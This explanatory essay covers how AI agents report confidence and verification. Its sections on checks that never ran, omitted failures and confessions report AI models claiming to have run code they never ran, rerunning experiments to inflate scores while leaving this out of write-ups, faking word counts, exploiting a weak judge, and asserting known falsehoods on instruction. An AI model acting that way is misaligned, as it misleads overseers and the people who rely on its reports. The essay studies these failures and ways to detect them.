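SWE-Smith is a set of artificial programming problems. Of the three rules, multiplying gave the best calibration and the worst ranking on both sets. This would be expected if multiplying helps by lowering the figures to a realistic level, without adding information about which runs failed.

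If so, another way of lowering the stated confidences should close much of the gap. An appendix to the paper tests this with temperature scaling, which fits one number, T, on graded development tasks and replaces each confidence's odds with their T-th root. A confidence of 90% has odds of 9 to 1, so T = 2 gives 3 to 1, or 75%. Scaling cut the ECE of direct statements from 0.49 to 0.16 on EnterpriseOps-Gym and from 0.41 to 0.14 on SkillsBench. It brought the graphs' ECE to 0.07 and 0.06, so their lead shrank from 0.36 to 0.09 on the first benchmark and from 0.30 to 0.08 on the second.

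Even the remaining lead may overstate what the graphs add. Temperature scaling pulls confidence towards 50% but can't move it from above 50% to below. The agents succeeded on only 39% of the EnterpriseOps-Gym tasks, so a directly stated confidence of 90% stays too high on average, however much it is scaled. Using the correction that worked so well for GPT's predictions on SWE-bench Pro would be a fairer test, because it can also shift all the confidence figures down.

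How far multiplication lowers the figures also depends on the model. Qwen's average confidence was 70%, 39% and 48%, close to the real success rates. When GPT-5.6 Sol built and scored the graphs, the average on EnterpriseOps-Gym was only 15%, far below the real 39%. Unnecessary claims also lower the product. Three judge models rated, on average, only 42% to 64% of the smaller claims in Qwen's graphs for that benchmark as necessary for the larger ones.

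Most of the improvement in calibration therefore seems to come from lowering inflated confidence numbers. The graphs are still worth their cost of 4 to 7 cents per run if someone reads them, because they show which claim and step to look at. Without the graph, the confidence number is still a sensible first estimate for an agent with no track record.

### Errors that come from tools

All these estimates rely on what the agent's tools returned, which can be wrong, as when a website gives the wrong opening year. Lin and colleagues point out that methods which examine only the model can't detect such errors, though the agent can sometimes reduce the doubt by repeating a query or checking a second source. Similarly, if an agent saves a guess in its notes without recording its confidence, it may later treat the guess as a fact.

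Some tools seem to make agents more overconfident than others. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared search, which returns text of uncertain quality, with running code, which returns a definite result. The comparison covers only questions that Qwen2.5 3B got wrong both with and without the tool, and the table gives the model's average confidence in those answers.

| Questions and tool | No tool | Told to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
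|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| MATH-500, running code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Searching raised the model's confidence in wrong answers. Running code lowered it, but 89% is still far too high for answers that are all wrong. The search questions were about facts and the coding questions were about mathematics, so the subject may explain part of the difference. The model is also very small.

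Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents with rewards for honest confidence. They were concerned that under RLCR's reward, right and wrong answers both earn 0 points when stated with 0% confidence. In their version, any right answer earns at least 1 point and any wrong answer at most 0. With both confidence terms weighted at 1, the reward is 2y − (q − y)², which is RLCR's with a right answer worth 2 points instead of 1. Stating the true probability still earns the highest expected reward. This kind of training cut ECE by up to 68% and improved AUROC by up to 17%, and the agents stayed better calibrated when they moved from a fixed copy of Wikipedia to live web search.

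### Agents that repeat one another

An agent can also get a false claim from another agent. Suppose the hall was equally likely to have opened in 1997 or 1998, and three agents who are each right 80% of the time all say 1998. The odds that they are right are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or 98%, if they worked independently, but only 4 to 1, or 80%, if two of them just repeated the first agent's answer. The organisers would see the same three answers either way.

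*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two causes of false agreement. Agents built on the same or similar models can make the same mistake separately, and agents that read one another's answers can drift towards the apparent majority view. The SWE-bench Pro programming tests show that models can share a mistake without any contact. Before the attempts, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks, but 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the reviewers looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right.

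Agents can become more confident by talking to each other, even when they gain no new evidence. In an example from *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), seven agents discussed whether spiders approach people. At first, four gave the right answer and three the wrong one, all with confidence between 55% and 63%. A plausible but weak argument then circulated for several rounds, and the group settled on the wrong answer. One agent went from 63% confidence in the right answer to 80% in the wrong one. In simulations with up to 10,000 agents, *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that, for four of the eight models, populations of agents confidently adopted false claims.

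Larger models resist this pressure better. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) placed a model among seven peers and had most or all of them give the same wrong answer. When all seven gave that answer, models with up to 4 billion parameters adopted it 28% of the time, compared with 7% for models with at least 27 billion. One dissenting peer made the larger models slightly less likely to conform but didn't help the small ones, which mostly kept the wrong answer until nearly half of their peers rejected it.

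Passing confidence along with each message may help agents discount weak claims, but Lin and colleagues warn that it can also strengthen conformity if the most confident agent is wrong. They instead describe a method that looks for copied votes by removing the messages an agent received and testing whether it would still have given the same answer. If the two agents that repeated "1998" change their answers without the first agent's message, their votes count for less, and the organisers are left with a figure closer to 80% than 98%.

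## Do agents truthfully report what they checked?

An agent that copied "1998" from another agent might report that it had confirmed the year on the hall's website. A verification status is also a claim, and it can mislead the organisers in four ways.

| Failure | What the agent reports | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a check that never ran | "I ran the tests and they pass" | It never ran them |
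| Overstating what a check showed | "The booking page works" | It tested that the page loads, but not that it takes payments |
| Omitting a failed check | "The tests pass" | They failed twice before they passed |
| Citing a source that doesn't support the claim | "You can eat at your seats, according to the hall's website" | The website allows food only in the foyer |

None of these requires intent to deceive. The agent may have misread the page or lost track of what it ran. The organisers are misinformed either way, but the remedy depends on the cause, because training an agent to be honest can't correct a mistake it hasn't noticed.

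### Checks that never ran

In April 2025, the research group Transluce described conversations in which a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code, although it had no tool to do so. When questioned, the model often defended the claim by inventing more details. In one case it claimed to have run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the result into its answer.

Halstead and Westover describe similar behaviour in o3-mini. In one prompt, they tell the model to carry out an algorithm exactly as written and stress that the right result matters. When a model doesn't write out its reasoning, it is hard to tell whether a false claim of success is a mistake or a deception, but they argue that o3-mini's reasoning frequently shows that the deception is intentional.

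Newer models do much better on at least one measure. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. According to Digital Applied (2026), the card gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of code, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the same rate held in ordinary use, two or three of every 50 summaries would still be dishonest. The rate doesn't show which of the four failures those summaries contained.

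*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes the card's review of 886 real sessions inside Anthropic, which identified six recurring patterns of failure. For example, Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. When an agent states a guess as a fact, many readers will assume it checked, even though it never explicitly said so. If the agent has to say whether it checked each claim, it must either admit that it didn't or make a false statement that someone can test.

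Honesty hasn't improved with every release. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models, because in some circumstances it more often follows a developer's instructions to assert things it knows are false. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. But if a developer tells an agent to report every check as passed, the agent might do so even when it knows some failed, and the organisers wouldn't see the instruction.

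### Failures left out of the report

Epoch AI, a research group, found both overstatement and omission when it asked two models to do research. Owen and Bye (2026) explain in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to invent a better way of training a model. Epoch compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

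Both models reported better results than that. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance between runs, so even a useless method will eventually score well if the agent tries often enough. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures. Sol didn't mention its reruns at all.

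Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably learned the human method in training, based its own method on it without saying so. Owen and Bye accept that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, and they can't tell how much of the behaviour was cheating, confusion or incoherence. A handful of write-ups is too few to show how often this happens, but the researchers had to check every result themselves.

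The erratic tests from the concert website show how much an omitted failure can matter. They pass 90% of the time if the fix worked and 50% of the time if it didn't, so a pass on a single run raises the probability that the fix worked from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%.

Now suppose the agent runs the tests up to three times, stopping once they pass, and reports only the pass. It will get a pass 99.9% of the time if the fix worked and 87.5% of the time if it didn't, so the report is almost no evidence that the fix worked.

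| What the organisers know | Probability that the fix worked |
|---|---|
| The tests ran once and passed | 64% |
| The tests passed at least once in up to three runs | 53% |
| The tests failed twice, then passed | 7% |

"The tests passed" is true in every row. An agent that leaves out two failures can therefore lead the organisers to estimate a probability of 64% when the full evidence supports 7%, without writing anything false.

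### Sources that don't support the claim

Most available figures on bad citations come from chatbots answering questions about the news. Popular Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news* describes a study in which journalists from 22 organisations reviewed anonymised answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%, according to Status-Q's *Fake (AI) News*. The 31% includes answers with missing attributions, so the share that cited a source that misled the reader is lower.

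Access to the source doesn't prevent the problem. In December 2024, the BBC gave the same four assistants access to its website and asked them about the news. More than 10% of their answers incorrectly attributed quotations to BBC articles, according to Tech.co's *Study*. Both tests are old for products like these, so the current rates could be quite different.

An agent's source is often the output of a tool. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi K2.5 on almost 5,000 simulated workplace tasks. A language model graded how well the tools' outputs supported the agent's claims, and the average was 3.7 out of 5. The agent completed more of the required steps when a simulated user steered it, but its claims had less support. Kimi also simulated the tools and the user, so the scores might change with real ones.

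### Answers that change from day to day

An answer can present a figure as current even if nobody has checked that it is. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested this in 2026 by asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff graded the answers to 22 questions by hand. Their criteria included whether a chatbot expressed uncertainty, recognised that its knowledge might be out of date, and gave materially the same answer each time.

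Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many chatbot answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change of policy. Several gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Chatbots were also clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, and in one of them a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

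The report's full title attributes "a confidence problem" to chatbots. Someone who asks only on Sunday can't know that Monday's answer will be different unless the chatbot expresses doubt or dates its information. The grading covers whether chatbots communicate uncertainty but doesn't measure calibration, so it can't show how much their confidence should have changed when their answers did.

A changed answer isn't always better. In an earlier trial, Full Fact compared chatbots' answers before and after it published its fact checks. Grok at first falsely claimed that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". After the fact check was published, Grok corrected this but claimed that Mamdani wasn't the mayor. A single status for the whole answer would have hidden that one error had replaced another, which is a reason to give each claim its own status.

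### Confessions

Developers can also train a model to admit what it did wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second output, which the model writes after its answer when a system message requests it. The confession has three parts:

1. A list of the instructions, stated or implied, that the answer should have followed.
2. An analysis of whether the answer followed each one.
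3. A list of uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.

During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer. Suppose an agent earns one point if a grader accepts its claim that the tests pass. If the agent admits in the same report that it never ran them, it loses the point. If it admits this in a separate confession instead, it keeps the point and earns another for confessing accurately. Training still rewards the unsupported claim, however, and OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it.

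In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model decided in its reasoning to approximate the counts, then wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as if it had counted. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement and that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

#### How many faults go unconfessed

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess 4.4% of the time.

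By that definition, the 4.4% is a share of all answers, so 44 in every 1,000 would contain an unconfessed fault. The organisers would want to know what share of faults go unconfessed, which depends on how many answers are faulty. If 500 of the 1,000 answers broke an instruction, the model failed to confess 8.8% of its faults, but if only 100 did, it failed to confess 44%. The tests were meant to provoke faults, so the true figure is probably nearer 8.8% than 44%. False alarms matter too, since a model that confessed to a fault in every answer would miss none.

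The training doesn't require anyone to know whether the model followed its instructions. It relies on the assumption that giving a truthful account, backed by evidence, is easier for a model than inventing one that convinces the judge. OpenAI tested this by deliberately using a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, which scored higher with the weak judge but became less accurate according to a stronger evaluator. Its confessions became more accurate, and by the end of training it was admitting nearly all its failures.

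This is encouraging, but OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computing and data. A more capable model might be better at inventing a convincing story, and the assumption could then fail.

Almost all the missed faults occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. If an agent misreads the opening year on the hall's website, it can honestly confess that it checked the year and found no problem. A confession is therefore better evidence of what the agent believes it did than of whether its claims are true.

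### Statuses generated from the tool log

A tool log doesn't depend on what the agent has noticed or is willing to admit. The software that runs the tools records each command and its result, and another program can use those entries to write the status:

1. The agent writes a claim and points to the log entry for its check.
2. If there is no such entry, the program writes "not checked".
3. If the check broke down, the program writes "could not be checked".
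4. Otherwise, the program copies the result and lists every other run of the same check, including failures.

The agent can add an explanation but can't edit the status. For the erratic tests, an agent might write "Checked: the tests pass", while the program would write "Three runs on the same code: failed, failed, passed".

| Failure | Confession | Status from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Check never ran | Catches it if the agent knows and admits it | Catches it if the log covers every tool |
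| Result overstated | Catches it if the agent sees the gap | Shows the result, but not whether the claim follows from it |
| Failed check omitted | Catches it if the agent remembers and admits it | Catches it if the program lists every run |
| Source doesn't support the claim | Misses an honest misreading | Catches unopened pages and altered quotations, but not wrong conclusions |

Logs are most useful for catching invented checks and omitted failures, but the program that reads them still needs careful rules. An agent could run a command that only prints "all tests passed", so the program has to look at the command as well as its output. The agent could also weaken the tests before running them. Sun and colleagues' verifier accepted two failing attempts because it relied on files the agent had changed.

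Reruns are harder to recognise when they aren't exact copies. Epoch AI's researchers could see from the transcripts that the models were repeating runs to get a good score, but a program would need a rule for when two slightly different training runs count as the same experiment. Some checks also leave no entry in the log. If the agent rereads a page already in its prompt, it doesn't call a tool, so the program would wrongly write "not checked".

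An accurate log entry can also mislead. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes four Claude agents that tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. They had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. A log of sending attempts would support "I emailed 300 people", although the agents had contacted far fewer. Most of the emails also contained factual errors or made-up details, which the log wouldn't show.

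Neither method catches a wrong conclusion drawn from an accurate quotation. Suppose the hall's website says "Food is welcome in the foyer", and the agent copies the sentence correctly but concludes that the audience may eat in their seats. The log shows that the agent opened the page and that the quotation matches. The agent doesn't confess the error because it hasn't noticed it. To find the error, the organisers or a separate checker would have to compare the quotation with the claim.

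## How readers interpret and use confidence reports

Readers take more from a confidence report than its number, because the wording also affects them. The agent could write either of these sentences about the concert hall:

- "I'm 70% sure that the hall opened in October 1998."
- "There's a 70% chance that the hall opened in October 1998."

A statement using "sure" and one using "chance" can give the same probability, but "sure" sounds more natural for a half-remembered date and "chance" for a prize draw. English speakers therefore have a rough way to signal whether their doubt comes from ignorance or from chance.

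### "80% sure" and "an 80% chance"

Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, tested whether people use words like "sure" and "confident" differently from words like "chance" and "likely". They compared the two groups of words in 965 expressions of uncertainty collected from two years of the New York Times.

| Statements | Share using "chance" or "likely" words |
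|---|---|
| About the future | 71% |
| About the present | 46% |
| About the past | 45% |
| Based on calculation or logic | 94% |
| Based on trends or facts | 79% |
| Based on intuition or no stated source | 51% |

The pattern fits the distinction between chance and ignorance, since the past is fixed and the future often isn't. But nearly half the statements about the past used "chance" words, so a single phrase is weak evidence of what the speaker meant.

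When 154 students chose whether a phrase with "sure" or one with "chance" sounded more natural for various events, they picked "sure" slightly more often for events they considered more knowable. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of knowability raised the share choosing "sure" by about three percentage points. The probability also mattered, averaging 75% when students chose "sure" and 53% when they chose "chance", so someone who says "sure" may simply think the event is probable.

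People notice the difference when they see both phrases together. In one example, Colin says he is 70% sure he'll win a poker tournament, and Shane says there is a 70% chance that he will. Students decided which man was thinking about his own skill and which about the skill of all the players. On average, they gave the predicted answer on 7.8 of ten such items, compared with the 5 expected from guessing. However, people reading an agent's report would see only one of the two phrases.

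The wording of a question can also change which evidence people use to answer it. Ülkümen and colleagues told 299 students how often a friend, Tom, wore a cap, and how strong an impression they had of seeing him in one the day before. Students who completed "I am __% sure" relied more on the impression, while those who completed "there is a __% chance" relied more on Tom's habits. The two groups gave similar numbers on average.

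#### "I am" and "there is"

In five studies, Løhre and Teigen (2016) compared "I am 70% certain" with "It is 70% certain" and "There is a 70% probability". According to the summary in Fox and Ülkümen's *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)* (2017), listeners took "I am" as the speaker's personal view and trusted it less than "it is" and "there is", which sounded more objective and reliable.

Several of those studies changed "I am" to "there is" and "certain" to "probability" at the same time. Fox and Ülkümen separated the two changes by asking 192 people to rate eight sentences about whether it would rain tomorrow. The table gives the average ratings for four of these sentences, on scales from 1 to 4. A high objectivity score means the sentence seemed to reflect facts or calculation. A high frequency score means the speaker seemed to be thinking about how often it rains after similar signs, and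 a low one means the speaker seemed to be thinking about the current signs.

| Start of the sentence | Objectivity | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| "I am 80% sure" | 2.08 | 2.33 |
| "It is 80% sure" | 2.89 | 2.32 |
| "I'd say there is an 80% chance" | 1.81 | 2.47 |
| "There is an 80% chance" | 3.01 | 2.40 |

Removing the "I" raised objectivity ratings by about one point across all eight sentences. Replacing "sure" or "certain" with "chance" or "probability" raised the frequency rating by only 0.13. Fox and Ülkümen caution that the two scales may not be comparable, but an increase of 0.13 is too small for an agent to rely on one word to tell readers whether its doubt comes from chance or ignorance.

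An agent that says "There's a 70% chance that the hall opened in October 1998" risks making a half-remembered date sound like the result of a calculation. Saying "I'm 70% sure, but I haven't looked it up" avoids this and tells readers why the agent is unsure.

The speakers in these studies were people. In its review of earlier work, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment on language models by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." changed how much people trusted a model's answers and relied on them. The results depended heavily on the exact phrase.

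### What people think a chatbot's confidence means

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans who used AI at least weekly and showed them designs for a chatbot that displayed its confidence. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the figure meant. The table shows how four of their interpretations apply to an answer that contains 20 claims and is labeled "85% confident".

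| Interpretation | What the reader would expect |
|---|---|
| The probability that the answer is correct | Of 100 answers with this label, 85 are correct |
| The share of the answer that is accurate | 17 of the 20 claims are true |
| How closely the answer follows its source | Most of it matches the source, which may itself be wrong |
| The chatbot has already checked the answer | There is no need to check it again |

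Several people switched between interpretations during the interview. Warren and colleagues point out that someone who thinks the chatbot has already checked its answer will check less than someone who reads 85% as a probability. Stating separately whether the answer has been checked could prevent that mistake, and attaching the probability to a single claim would rule out reading 85% as "17 of the 20". The interviews covered eight people aged 16 to 29, so they show possible misunderstandings but not how common they are.

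Most participants preferred percentages to labels such as "high", although some objected that a percentage doesn't show how it was calculated. They also wanted sources, ideally with the relevant passage beside the claim. One admitted she probably wouldn't check a source if she was in a rush, and another had followed links to websites that didn't exist.

In a survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, about 95% said they sometimes checked a chatbot's answers, about 4% said they never did, and about 1% said they always did. The most common ways to check were searching online and looking at the chatbot's sources, and asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common. But 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot lacked confidence about health, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipes. People seem to want this information more than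 they are willing to ask for it, so agents have a reason to provide it without being asked.

### How confidence labels and sources change trust

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each person looked at one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either correct or incorrect, and it appeared in one of six versions:

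- with no indicator;
- with a small label giving high or low confidence;
- with the same label in a more prominent bubble;
- with a confidence of 85% or 30%;
- with icons of its sources;
- with source icons and a sentence expressing high or low confidence, such as a remark that plant experts agree.

People rated the chatbot, learned whether its answer was correct, and rated it again. All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 5.

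Before they learned which answers were correct, readers rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. They rated correct answers at 3.78 and incorrect answers at 3.63, which is also a difference of 0.15. The confidence indicators therefore affected readers' ratings only slightly, and readers rated wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones. One wrong answer multiplied a force of 4 newtons by a mass of 2 kilograms to get an acceleration of 8, instead of dividing to get 2.

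The type of indicator also made little difference. Small labels and source icons produced the highest initial trust and percentages the lowest, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. The ratings often didn't differ reliably from those for an answer with no indicator.

Higher trust isn't necessarily better, since half the versions of the answer were wrong. The researchers also assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was correct, so readers couldn't use the indicators to tell right answers from wrong ones. The experiment can show whether an indicator influences readers, but not whether an accurate one would help them reject wrong answers.

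#### Why the effect disappeared

Once people learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on their trust or overall impression. They no longer needed an indicator to judge whether the answer was right. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average if the answer was correct and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong.

Indicators can still be useful. The organisers have to decide whether to print the opening date before they know whether it is correct, so the ratings people gave before learning the truth are closer to their situation. People also judged the chatbot mainly on whether its one answer was right, although a chatbot that gives 30% confidence to a wrong answer may be perfectly calibrated.

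Trust fell by an average of 0.57 after a high-confidence answer and 0.41 after a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors damage trust more, and suggest that developers might prefer cautious indicators. The difference is small, though, and may exist partly because people shown high confidence started with more trust to lose. An agent that deliberately understated its confidence would also be miscalibrated, and readers might waste time checking claims that were almost certainly true.

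People trusted the medical answers least, whichever confidence indicator they saw. The results might be different if people had to act on an answer, or if they used the same chatbot for weeks and could learn how often the answers it gave with 85% confidence were right.

### Longer answers seem more reliable

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether readers can tell right answers from wrong ones from the model's explanation alone. In the first experiment, people read a question, the model's answer and its usual explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from its token probabilities. The table gives the AUROC of each.

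| Model and questions | Internal confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, so they missed most of the information about errors in the models' token probabilities. Their estimates were also less well calibrated than the models' internal confidence, and usually too high. Part of that overestimate may come from the questions, which the researchers picked to cover a wide range of internal confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of them right, and people used to easier questions could reasonably have expected higher accuracy. The choice of questions can't explain why readers were so poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

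In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanation. Readers' confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, although the longer explanations didn't help them recognise errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a phrase such as "I am not sure".

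Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the existing responses in which it already did. For these responses, readers' estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better. Even simple phrases can therefore help, provided that the model's confidence is informative and its words reflect it.

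But better estimates did not lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, people's own answers were no more accurate when the wording matched. Most people lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of those cases. Readers who know that an answer is doubtful also need a way to find a better one, such as the name of a source that could settle it.

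### When wrong advice replaces "I don't know"

Readers can also decline to answer, but AI advice makes them much less likely to do so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their model nearly always got wrong, so people who followed its advice would usually be wrong too.

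In one experiment, some people could ask for advice and others couldn't. Half of each group also had money at stake, gaining 10 cents for a right answer, losing 10 for a wrong one and getting nothing for declining.

| Group | Declined to answer | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, no money | 17% | 28% | 30 |
| Advice, no money | 1% | 10% | 76 |
| No advice, money | 21% | 33% | 38 |
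| Advice, money | 2% | 17% | 74 |

With those payoffs, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. If the confidence ratings are read as percentages, people with advice had good reason to answer, since their ratings averaged 74. Their mistake was believing the advice. People without advice weren't very cautious either, because they answered 79% of the questions even though their ratings averaged only 38.

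The money made people slightly more careful. They asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and more of their answers were right. In a later experiment, the researchers reminded people of the payoffs before every question. People with advice then declined to answer 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it. The result was similar when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines. Without money at stake, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

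These experiments can't show how often AI advice misleads people in ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues made the advice wrong on purpose, and newer models such as GPT-5.5 often got all but the hardest question right. The researchers also didn't vary how confident the advice sounded. If the same wrong answers had come with "I'm 20% sure", more people might have declined.

AI advice can raise or lower people's confidence. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports an experiment with 440 people, who became less confident in their own judgements when AI advice contradicted them. The drop was larger among people who rejected the advice. One possible reason for the difference is that few people remember a film's details, so the advice filled a gap instead of challenging a view they already held.

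### How much detail to show

A confidence report can contain more than anyone will read. The example record for the food policy had eight fields. A report with 50 such claims would have 400 entries, which would take more than half an hour to read at five seconds each. The organisers would probably skip most of them.

Extra detail can also make a claim more convincing than it should be. Steyvers and colleagues found this with explanations, and a long record of checks might have the same effect even if none of them tested the claim. Precision may have a similar effect. *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals may be more likely* (Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, 2019) reports that people see a forecast with a wide range as less certain, even though a wide range is more likely to be right. Similarly, "the hall opened between 1995 and 2000" is more likely to be true than "the hall opened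 in October 1998", but it may sound less certain. However, a precise probability doesn't always inspire trust. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, percentages got the lowest initial trust.

An agent that hedges only its doubtful claims helps readers choose which ones to check. Hedging every claim avoids false precision, but it gives readers no more help with that choice than reporting 70% confidence in every claim. Readers may also learn to ignore a warning that appears everywhere. Warren and colleagues' experiment couldn't test this because each person saw only one conversation.

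Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's answers made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, but more likely to reject right ones.

The strongest case for keeping all the fields is that people aren't the only readers. A program can sort 400 entries in an instant, and another agent can repeat a check or notice that ten start times come from the same timetable. The full record could stay in a file while the organisers see a short list:

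- **Opening date:** "I'm 70% sure it was October 1998. I haven't checked; the hall's website should say."
- **Prize draw:** "An online buyer has a 70% chance of winning. Nobody can know more before the draw."
- **Food:** "The hall's website allows cold food at your seat." A link opens the quotation and the date of the check.

This suits the people Warren and colleagues interviewed, who preferred details that opened within the conversation. But the program then decides which doubts people see. If it hides every claim marked "checked and supported", it will also hide the claims marked that way by mistake, so the organisers need to be able to open the full record.

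Warren and colleagues and Steyvers and colleagues tested confidence labels, sources and explanations, but didn't give readers separate fields for chance and ignorance, so their results don't show whether those fields are worth the extra reading time. A direct test would measure what people do as well as how much they trust the report. The three 50% claims about the choir, the food policy and the start time would work well. One group would see only the probabilities, another would also see separate figures for chance and ignorance, and a third would see the reason for each doubt in words. Everyone would choose whether to answer, abstain, search or ask. Choosing the best action for each claim earns one point more than following the best rule that uses only the probability, so the groups' scores would show how much of that point each format helps people gain.
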